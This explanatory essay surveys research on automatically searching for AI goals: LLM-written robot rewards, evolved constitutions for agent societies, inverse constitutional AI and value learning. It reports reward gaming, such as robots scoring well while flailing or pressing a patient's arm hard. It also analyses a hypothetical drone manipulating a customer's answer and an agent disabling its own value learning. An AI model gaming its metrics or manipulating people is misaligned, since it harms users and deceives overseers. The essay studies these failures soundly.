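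*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) treats reward revision as debugging. In one of its grid worlds, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded 2.3% of the time with no extra reward and 97.6% of the time after a language model had written a reward and corrected its faults. A common fault was reward flooding, in which the agent keeps collecting small bonuses without finishing the task. But much of the benefit came from telling the model about common faults. When Wang and colleagues gave the same warnings to a model that wrote its reward in one attempt, revision had no statistically significant advantage in any of six comparisons after correction for multiple tests.

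Newer searches have extended the lead over human designers. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three roles, which propose unusual rewards, stabilize good ones and combine them. In the paper's tests on six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where training on success alone scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) lets an AI agent read the full record of past candidates and plan its own search. The reward functions it found improved success on two-handed manipulation tasks by 29.9% over the average of competing methods. The agent cannot run the scoring program or edit the recorded scores. This precaution makes sense for any search by a capable agent, since changing the score would be easier than finding a better reward.

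### A comparison on equal terms

Papers in this field have generally used different tasks, language models and training procedures, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD, which reimplements 14 published methods in one framework. It distinguishes supervised methods, which use the benchmark's score during the search, from unsupervised methods, which don't.

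The researchers compared six methods on up to 21 tasks. Five were supervised by this definition:

- Eureka keeps the best reward from each round.
- REvolve maintains several separate populations of rewards.
- RF-Agent explores a branching tree of revisions.
- R* exchanges parts between rewards and tunes their numbers.
- CARD writes one reward per round and screens it before training.

The sixth, RDA, is Lee and colleagues' unsupervised system, which selects rewards by having a model watch the trained robot. Every method had five rounds of eight candidates except CARD, which trained far fewer policies. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

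REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another. CARD used about a tenth as much training as the rest and did worse, but by less than one might expect.

The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some of their own, and switched them on one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

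- testing the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version;
- summarizing the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- showing the model the last four turns of its work;
- scoring candidates by task success.

Most of the others, including many that the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or uncertain effects. The last item on the list concerns the criterion rather than the method of search.

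They also built two new recipes. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its design before coding it, and the system picks the best version of each policy as described above. The judging model gives finer-grained scores and sees numerical data from the simulator. The system keeps the current best reward until another beats it.

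ERA-S follows the same recipe, but its ranking signal is the benchmark's own reward instead of the judging model's ratings. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the ranking over all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers left out the tasks used in development. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can produce strong results, and they expect further search to find better recipes.

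### What the scores left out

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot had completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched their idea of how to do the task. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

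| Group of tasks | Example | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | a robot arm opens a drawer | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | a simple simulated body runs or balances | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | a robot arm feeds a patient or scratches an itch | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | a humanoid robot walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 |

The two lowest figures probably have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, and the benchmark's scores may have been correct in many of those cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters' scores averaged 0.45 and the benchmark's averaged 0.24. On HumanoidBench, the raters' average was lower than the benchmark's, at 0.10 against 0.33, because they didn't think the movement they saw counted as walking or crawling.

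HumanoidBench's walking task rewards a robot for staying upright, moving forward at about one metre per second and using little effort. Of the 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reward needed to count as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The reward itself therefore did not distinguish walking from other movements that score well.

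In a more serious case, from Assistax, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's main reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The robot did badly on another Assistax reward, meant to reflect human preferences, but none of the searches used that one to select rewards.

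The ratings came from only two people, both of whom helped write the paper, and the correlation for Assistax is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76. But the findings about hopping and contact force don't depend on precise ratings. Such omissions also occur outside these benchmarks. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe how its gait should change, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one trained for speed alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not fully match what people intend, and that many open-ended tasks have no fitness function.

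### Letting a model write the test

Unsupervised methods are meant for tasks without a fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which needs only a description of the system and an objective in plain English. A language model proposes a way to measure performance and turns it into code. LEARN-Opt repeats this to make three independent scoring programs, then chooses the reward function that most of them rank highest.

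The best of ten LEARN-Opt runs was comparable to or better than the best of ten Eureka runs on most of five tasks. The average run did less well. When Cardenoso and Caarls retrained robots with new random seeds, the average reward function from either method did worse than the benchmark's own on every task. For a four-legged robot told to run forward as fast as possible, LEARN-Opt's reward functions produced an average speed of 5.30, compared with 7.04 for the benchmark's. When Cardenoso and Caarls supplied their own measure of success, LEARN-Opt's average rose to 7.01.

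These results depend on human-written metrics more than the method's description suggests. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten runs with metrics they wrote, so a user without such a metric couldn't pick it the same way. They also used those metrics to check how many scoring programs the system should have.

The task descriptions also contain much of the success criterion. In one task, a robot has to open a cabinet drawer. The description given to LEARN-Opt defines "open" as a joint position greater than 0.35, the same threshold used in the final evaluation. The phrase "as fast as possible" translates just as directly into average forward speed. LEARN-Opt usefully turns such sentences into code, but people had already decided what success meant.

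RDA has to interpret less precise instructions. It uses a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, to split an instruction into subtasks and score how well the trained robot performs each one. In one experiment, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka found a reward that taught the robot to throw the package, which satisfied the benchmark's success check.

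Under an early RDA reward, the robot learned to lean its torso against the package. One of the model's subtasks already called for both hands on the back of the package, so the model gave the robot half marks for that subtask and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. The model then changed the reward so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. Within two rounds, the robot was reliably delivering the package, but its score for following the instruction kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this score and Eureka averaged 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate.

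Both systems received the same instruction, so RDA's advantage seems to come mainly from judging the whole performance instead of only where the package ended up. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, including the requirement to maintain contact, but the instruction in this example didn't mention using both hands. The model added that, presumably because it had learned how people usually push boxes. A model can usefully fill in many details that nobody thinks to write down, but it can also get them wrong. If the person who wanted the package moved didn't mind the robot leaning on it, the later rounds corrected something that wasn't a fault.

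The evidence for RDA's better behaviour also comes from a model. GPT-5 guided the search, and GPT-4.1 then scored videos of the results against the same instruction. If both models misread the instruction in the same way, the final score might not reveal it. RDA also had some access to the benchmark's definition of success, because its prompts include the environment's code, which contains the success condition. One reward function it wrote, for plugging in a charger, checks that condition directly and adds a bonus four times as large as any other term when it is met.

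The judge may also become less accurate as the robots improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, roughly twice as much as for low-scoring ones. Human ratings differed by about 0.23 regardless of the policy's score. The sample was small, and the researchers call these differences tentative. ERA-U's results suggest that a model's judgement can still guide a search well, but the researchers chose its settings by measuring task success, so the benchmark score influenced those settings even though no individual search had access to it.

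LEARN-Opt and RDA therefore still need a criterion, which comes from the task description and a model's interpretation of it. This avoids the vicious circle described earlier because people write the description before the search begins, and an independent measure can expose a bad interpretation. All these experiments had such a measure, but a task that really needed an unsupervised method would not.

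### Goals without a success check

These experiments answer one objection to searching for goals. People can say what result they want without knowing which reward will produce it, and a search can then find a reward that works better than an expert's. But a reward that trains a robot well doesn't necessarily describe what people want from it any better.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this by measuring how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores differences known not to affect the best behaviour. In 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only one and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also barely predicted how well a policy would score. The searches improved the robots' performance without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's official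 statement of the objective, as expected if the searches were mainly finding better ways to teach the robots.

They also relied on being able to fail repeatedly without harm. A typical search in the BIRD comparison trained 40 policies and needed only one good result. A robot that crushes a simulated arm harms nobody, and the next attempt starts from the same state. If an advanced AI ran a hospital or advised a government, a candidate goal might affect real people, and its effects might take years to appear. A simulation could test the goal only against effects that its designers had modelled, and they would still have to decide which simulated outcomes counted as good.

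A more realistic, narrower use would be to search for rewards that train the measurable parts of good behaviour, then inspect the results for requirements the developers left out. The BIRD study suggests that inspection needs instruments as well as people, because people watching a video can see that a robot is hopping backwards but not how hard it is pressing on an arm. Where no measurement exists, the search has to rely on the written description, which can omit the same requirements. For example, an instruction to scratch an itch doesn't normally specify how hard to press.

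## Searching for written principles

The candidates in a search for a goal can also be constitutions, which are sets of plain-language principles for an AI system to follow. Their main attraction is that people can read and debate them. A nurse could read ten principles for a care robot, argue with a colleague about one and cross out another. She could do much less with a page of reward code, and nothing with the weights of a neural network. Principles can also use words such as "polite" and "harmless" that nobody knows how to define in code, but the effect of the principles then depends on how a model interprets those words.

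The search still needs a criterion. Some researchers score a constitution by how well a simulated society does under it, and others by how well it predicts choices people have already made.

### Evolving rules for a small society

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents, each controlled by a language model, on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. A game lasted 40 turns. On each turn an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. An attack had a 25% chance of killing its target.

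Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had deposited the least, so at most two of the six could survive. This gave agents a reason to sabotage one another, because an agent could avoid elimination by making another deposit less than it did.

All six agents followed the same constitution, which received a stability score:

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

$P$ is productivity, the average share of the two projects that the agents completed. $V$ is the fraction of agents alive at the end. $C$ is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten and capped at 1.

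The search started from an adversarial constitution with instructions for agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put themselves first. A language model revised constitutions using their scores, productivity and conflict rates. Kumar and colleagues kept three separate populations of ten constitutions and copied the best fifth of each into a neighbouring population every five rounds. Separate populations make the whole search less likely to settle on a mediocre idea, as happened in one run with a single population, where agents used 65% of their actions to communicate and the score never passed 0.255.

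Over 30 rounds, the best score rose from 0 to 0.577. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winner with three other constitutions over ten games each:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

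The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority:

1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of the lowest teammate.
3. If you are standing on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Otherwise, move towards whatever your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Announce a location only if it holds at least two needed resources.
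7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn.

Agents with these rules spent 0.9% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. In one game under the latter rules, an agent carrying wood cited the honesty rule and used its turn to announce where it had found the wood, when it could have deposited the wood instead.

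The evolved rules are closer to a manual for this game than to a set of values. The last rule ends with "Minimizing conflict protects score", which would no longer be a reason for peace if the scoring changed. As with Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents, the search found a way to do well on a test that people had already chosen.

The comparison with the constitution Claude wrote is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues describe that constitution as written with explicit knowledge of the objective, but the prompt in their appendix contains an explanation of the game and a statement that there is no explicit winner, not the stability score. Claude also had only one attempt, while the search used feedback from about 180 simulated games. The prompt for revising constitutions included a question about whether agents were wasting turns, which may have helped the search cut back on messages.

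### The weights behind the ranking

The three weights determine how much each event in the game changes the score. One more survivor adds 0.3/6, or 0.05. The shelter makes up half of productivity, so completing it adds 0.25. An agent's life is therefore worth a fifth as much as the shelter, or 30 units of wood. One attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, which is equivalent to 12 units of wood. Kumar and colleagues chose weights that put productivity first, and they acknowledge that any specific formula for social welfare requires value judgements.

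The weights also affect the ranking. The evolved constitution scores 0.456 for productivity and 0.100 for survival, with no deduction for conflict, for a total of 0.556. The helpful, harmless and honest rules score 0.149 + 0.100 = 0.249. Claude's rules score 0.254 + 0.100 − 0.018 = 0.336, slightly more than the published 0.332. The adversarial rules score below zero, which the formula sets to 0.

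Survival is the same for the last three constitutions in the table, so only productivity and conflict separate them. If $w_P$ is the weight on productivity and $w_C$ the weight on conflict, the helpful, harmless and honest rules beat Claude's when

$$0.30\,w_P > 0.51\,w_P - 0.09\,w_C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w_C > \frac{0.21}{0.09}\,w_P \approx 2.3\,w_P.$$

In the published score, the conflict weight is only 0.4 times the productivity weight. With weights of 0.2 for productivity, 0.3 for survival and 0.5 for conflict, the helpful, harmless and honest rules would win narrowly, by 0.160 to 0.157. Someone who considered violence between agents unacceptable might well choose weights like these. Claude's rules led to about one attack or theft per game.

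Kumar and colleagues tested 27 combinations of weights and found that the ranking stayed the same in all of them. But they left Claude's constitution out of that test, and the conflict weight never exceeded 0.75 times the productivity weight.

None of the other three constitutions did better than the evolved one on any of the three measures, so no reweighting would put it below them as long as productivity had some positive weight. The choice of what to measure mattered more than the weights. The score doesn't include honesty, so a rule requiring it could raise the score only by raising productivity or reducing violence. Kumar and colleagues present the survival term as concern for the worst-off, but the Overseer removed four agents under every constitution. A constitution could improve survival only by stopping the agents from killing one another.

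Agents can also write their own constitution, but researchers still have to choose what it should achieve. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved constitutions with ones that agents propose and vote on, both starting from a blank page. The researchers prompt voters to consider whether an amendment will improve the society's stability and cooperation, which gives them a standard for judging the rules.

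### Evolving rules against an opponent

A constitution that works when everyone follows it may fail against agents with other aims. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two factions of three agents each have their own constitution, and the search revises the constitutions in turn, each against the latest version of the other. The Blue faction starts with cooperative rules and the Red faction with rules for free-riding.

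In the public goods game, six agents put money into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among them. Each unit returns only 1.5/6 = 0.25 to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore does better by keeping its money, although everyone gains if everyone contributes. Agents can also pay to punish others.

Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Red had to learn to contribute to avoid punishment. A simpler possible explanation is that both factions just learned what the score rewarded. Red's score rewarded it for a full pool and penalized free-riding within its own faction, and nobody dies in this game, so the published formula has a maximum of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. This explanation is tentative because the paper also reports a Red score of 0.823 in a related run, which is above that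 maximum.

The same problem was easier to see on a larger grid. When the researchers scored each faction separately, the correlation between the two scores was only +0.088. Red worked on its own building projects, since harming Blue gained it nothing. The researchers then scored each faction by its lead over the other. Red evolved for 30 generations against the constitution from the earlier study but never overtook it. When both factions evolved and Red could observe everyone while Blue could observe only its own members, Red finished 0.415 ahead.

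The search did worse when its only objective was to make Blue fail. Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score. For comparison, the researchers wrote a 20-line program by hand that moves each Red agent towards the nearest agent outside its faction and attacks. It killed all the Blue agents by turn 8 and achieved a perfect fitness of 1. The evolved constitution reached 0.871 in generation 5, then declined to 0.508 by generation 30. Over that time it gained more rules, including some for productive work that the objective didn't reward.

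Noise caused part of the decline. The search scored each constitution on two games, so a weak one could win by luck. With five games each, the decline disappeared and the final fitness was 0.825. The researchers think the language model's tendency to propose productive rules also contributed, because a longer search with two games per constitution reached 0.917 before declining again.

The hand-written program had an advantage because it controlled the agents directly instead of relying on a language model to interpret its rules. Even so, a search over sentences missed a simple solution to a precisely stated objective. Most of the results come from single runs, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiments were repeated. Kumar and colleagues argue that the evolved rules are still useful as readable examples of attacks that developers can use to test other constitutions.

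### Recovering principles from people's choices

A search can avoid a formula with hand-chosen weights by using human choices as its criterion. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and look for a short constitution that would lead a model to make the same choices:

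$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here $c$ is a constitution with at most $n$ principles, $p_o$ is the set of original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices that model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The method has five steps:

1. Generate: a language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
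2. Cluster: the system groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Sample: it keeps one principle from each group.
4. Test: a model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the system counts how often the principle picks the answer that the person picked.
5. Filter: the system drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

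Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. A model with a constitution did about as well as one that picked the better answer without a constitution, because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. To test whether the principles carried any information, the researchers reversed all the labels. Without a constitution, the model agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, agreement on new pairs rose to 66%. In a larger version of the test, the figures were 34% and 61%.

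Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method with six language models on three sets of ordinary, unreversed choices. The constitutions predicted 64.5% of new choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An improved version, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they fail. It predicted 65.5% correctly.

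People's choices are inconsistent, so perfect prediction isn't realistic, but a short list of principles misses much of what is predictable. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between answers with a small number of readable features, such as whether an answer uses emojis. Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of the improvement over chance achieved by a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Other researchers try to read a reward model's implicit objectives directly.

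### Why the biases come back too

Inverse Constitutional AI scores a principle by how well it predicts people's choices, so a principle can score well even if people would not endorse it. For example, if people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, "select the longer answer" would agree with them 60 times and disagree 40 times, for a net score of 20.

Findeis and colleagues found principles of this kind in real data. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, the principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices it applied to. A preference for numbered lists matched 73% on AlpacaEval but applied to far fewer pairs.

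*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) later measured how strongly 10,000 Arena votes favoured particular traits. Its scale runs from −1 to 1 and combines how often a trait distinguishes the two answers with how well it predicts the vote beyond chance. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

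These figures are correlations, and the voters may have preferred longer answers because they were more complete, and lists because they were easier to read. But a model trained on a principle that rewards length would produce long answers whether or not they were more complete, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Replacing the voters with a model may strengthen the preference for length. In another dataset in the same study, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers more strongly than any group of human annotators did.

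The ranking also undervalues important principles that seldom apply. A principle that applies to five pairs in a hundred can have a net score of at most five, and by default the method discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. A rule about violent or illegal requests could easily fall below that threshold. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, only 9% of pairs had answers that differed in whether they engaged with such a request.

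Some of the preferences in the data are unsafe. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Arena by 31 percentage points, and that the answer people preferred was often toxic. In another dataset, annotators favoured refusals of violent or illegal requests. Constitutions fitted to these two datasets could contradict each other.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the Arena pairs and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its overall performance didn't suffer. They had to decide that the voters were wrong, which they couldn't have learned from the votes. Written principles make such decisions easier, because a person can see "overly lengthy" in the list and delete it, but someone still has to judge which principles are biases and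 which are values.

### Different lists and different readings

A constitution that predicts choices well may still be a poor account of them. Clifford and colleagues used two different language models to derive constitutions from the same conversations. The first constitution emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the second emphasized inviting the user to say more and, oddly, giving practical advice about cash flow. The first predicted 65.7% of new choices and the second 66.0%, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer either. Examples have the same problem, since many different goals can fit the same list of marks.

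A list of principles also doesn't determine a decision when the principles conflict. Suppose the principles are that answers should be accurate, brief and friendly, and one answer is more accurate while the other is briefer and friendlier. The second answer wins if each principle gets one vote, but the first wins if accuracy takes priority. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model following a constitution agreed with a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73% of the time. ICAI+ raised this to 78%. The evolved rules for the grid avoided some of this ambiguity because they had a strict order of priority.

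Different models can also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed about 72% of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model asked twice agreed with itself about 80% of the time, so noise explains only some of the disagreement. People who debate and approve a constitution are therefore approving only part of what will guide the system, because the rest comes from the model that applies it. Clifford and colleagues recommend finding cases where models or voting rules disagree, and having people revise the principles behind them before anyone uses the constitution for training.

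## Learning the goal from human behaviour and judgement

Inverse Constitutional AI infers a goal from people's choices, but the goal has to fit into a short list of sentences. Value learning allows reward functions or utility functions of any form, and evaluates each one by how well it fits the evidence about what people value.

Fitting the evidence is harder than it sounds, because people's behaviour reflects their mistakes and false beliefs as well as their values.

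### Weighing possible utility functions

Daniel Dewey gave an influential early formulation in 2011. According to the entry on *value learning* at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, he argued against simply giving an agent rewards to maximize, because rewards can come apart from what people value. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions instead, and it updates the probability of each one as evidence comes in. It chooses actions by this rule:

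$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $a$ is an action, and $h$ is one possible history of everything the agent does and observes. $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes the action. $U(h)$ is the score that utility function $U$ gives the history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given the evidence in $h$. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted total.

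*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to her workplace or her home. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants it at work ($U_W$) and a 40% chance that she wants it at home ($U_H$). If she wants it at work, she won't much mind finding it at home later, but if she is waiting at home, a sandwich on her desk is useless to her.

| | Delivered to work | Delivered to home |
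|---|---|---|
| $U_W$ (probability 0.6) | 10 | 8 |
| $U_H$ (probability 0.4) | 0 | 12 |

Flying to work has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and flying home has 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.6. The drone flies home, even though she probably wants lunch at work, because wrongly flying home would lower the score by 2, and wrongly flying to work would lower it by 12.

The drone could also phone her first, which lowers the score by 0.5 because the sandwich gets cold. If she answers truthfully, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 − 0.5 = 10.3. The drone therefore has a reason to ask that it would not have if it were certain of its goal, and this is much of the formulation's appeal.

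The formula requires the two utility functions to share a scale. Dividing both of $U_H$'s scores by six wouldn't change which outcome scores higher, but flying home would then score 5.6, and without a phone call the drone would go to work. Watching the customer can't reveal the scale, because multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number wouldn't change her best course of action.

Designers also have to choose the rule for updating $P(U \mid h)$, which is the criterion of this search. If the rule takes every answer at face value and the drone can talk the customer into answering "home", the drone would then be certain of $U_H$ and expect a score of 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, so manipulating her scores higher than asking her honestly. A better rule would leave the probabilities at 60% and 40%, because she'd have said "home" whatever she wanted. Manipulation would then score only 9.1. *Motivated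 Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that updates its values as selecting its future values, which can give it a motive to influence what they will be.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a different danger. A system that rates outcomes only by its current estimate of their value might predict that more training data would lower its rating of the outcome it now rates highest, and remove its own learning machinery to prevent this.

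### Behaviour, corrections and comparisons

Dewey's formula can use any kind of evidence. The main methods differ in what they look at and how they interpret it.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations of an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes one argument Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made for this approach in 2000, that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. A driver's preferences about speed and distance from other cars, for instance, still apply on an unfamiliar road. Engineers have used the method for self-driving vehicles, inferring costs from expert driving and applying them in new environments.

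Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits them all, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin. Most later methods assume that people are noisily rational, so that better options are likelier but not certain:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

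$Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after action $a$, and the sum runs over all available actions. A person choosing between two actions picks the better one about 73% of the time if its $Q$ is one unit higher, and about 95% of the time if it is three units higher.

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Anything the person does can be evidence about the reward function, including correcting the assistant. Fooling the person doesn't help the assistant, because its score depends on the true reward.

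Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a game with more than $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A correct action on a block earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point. Their assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then plans ahead. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

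Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for the expert. The result depended on a realistic model of people. Models that assumed people choose almost optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than those players did. The model Laidlaw and colleagues chose for training combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. Training also used known house plans to calculate the reward, so the assistant had to work out which house a person wanted but not what makes a house good.

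Reward modelling uses people's judgements of an AI's behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices:

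$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward model's score for output $x$. This is the noisy-choice rule again, applied to two outputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the training sequence that includes RLHF as the dominant way to build general AI assistants, so reward modelling is by far the most widely used of these methods. They also list its drawbacks, which are that annotators may approve of answers that only look helpful, that an assistant trained to produce a single highly rated reply has little reason to ask a question, and that strong optimization can exploit errors in the reward model.

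Assistance games are still mainly a research method, but researchers have begun applying them to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the hidden goal is a sentence describing what the user wants. The agent's internal model of users deliberately differs from the simulated users it is tested on, because a deployed assistant would not have a perfect model of its users.

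### Mistaking a means for an end

A sensible choice can be misleading evidence of what a person wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

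Standard reward learning tends to confuse these cases, because people choose options partly for what they lead to, and the method attributes the whole choice to the option itself. Marklund and colleagues use a simple mathematical example with three states to show how much harm this can do. The states could be days in a music fan's life. An ordinary day is worth 0 points to her, a day spent queueing for a concert is worth −1, and the concert the next day is worth 100. On average, she has 100 ordinary days before the next queue, so over a full cycle of 102 days she averages 99/102, or about 0.97 points a day.

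Suppose an AI sees that she always chooses to queue, and concludes that queueing is worth 5 points. By that measure, keeping her in the queue forever scores 5 points a day, while letting her attend concerts scores only 105/102, or about 1.03. The AI would keep her in the queue, even though she actually loses 1 point a day there. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in their example, provided the final reward is large and rare enough. They expect the problem to arise more widely but leave a general theorem to future work.

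### The smoker who wants to quit

Alice and the music fan both choose well by their own standards. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that doesn't account for them will treat them as preferences.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bad habits and biases. An observer can at best learn the policy $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

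Consider a woman who smokes whenever she has a craving and often tells her friends that she wants to quit. At least four pairs explain everything she does:

| How she chooses | What she values | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, except when cravings overpower her | Not smoking | Help her quit |
| Perfectly rationally | Smoking while saying that she wants to quit | Supply cigarettes and listen |
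| Anti-rationally, always picking what she values least | Anything except what she does now | Stop her from smoking and from talking about quitting |
| By fixed habits that ignore her values | Nothing | Nothing in particular |

The second and third explanations differ only in that both the planner and the reward are reversed. A planner that picks the action with the highest $R$ chooses the same action as one that picks the action with the lowest $-R$. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged for any pair, so the sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which she wants to smoke and her planner has the opposite faults.

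The problem goes beyond these four pairs. Given any policy and any reward function, some planner produces the policy from the reward function, even if only by ignoring the reward and always outputting that policy. Watching the smoker for longer wouldn't help, because the pairs all produce the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy.

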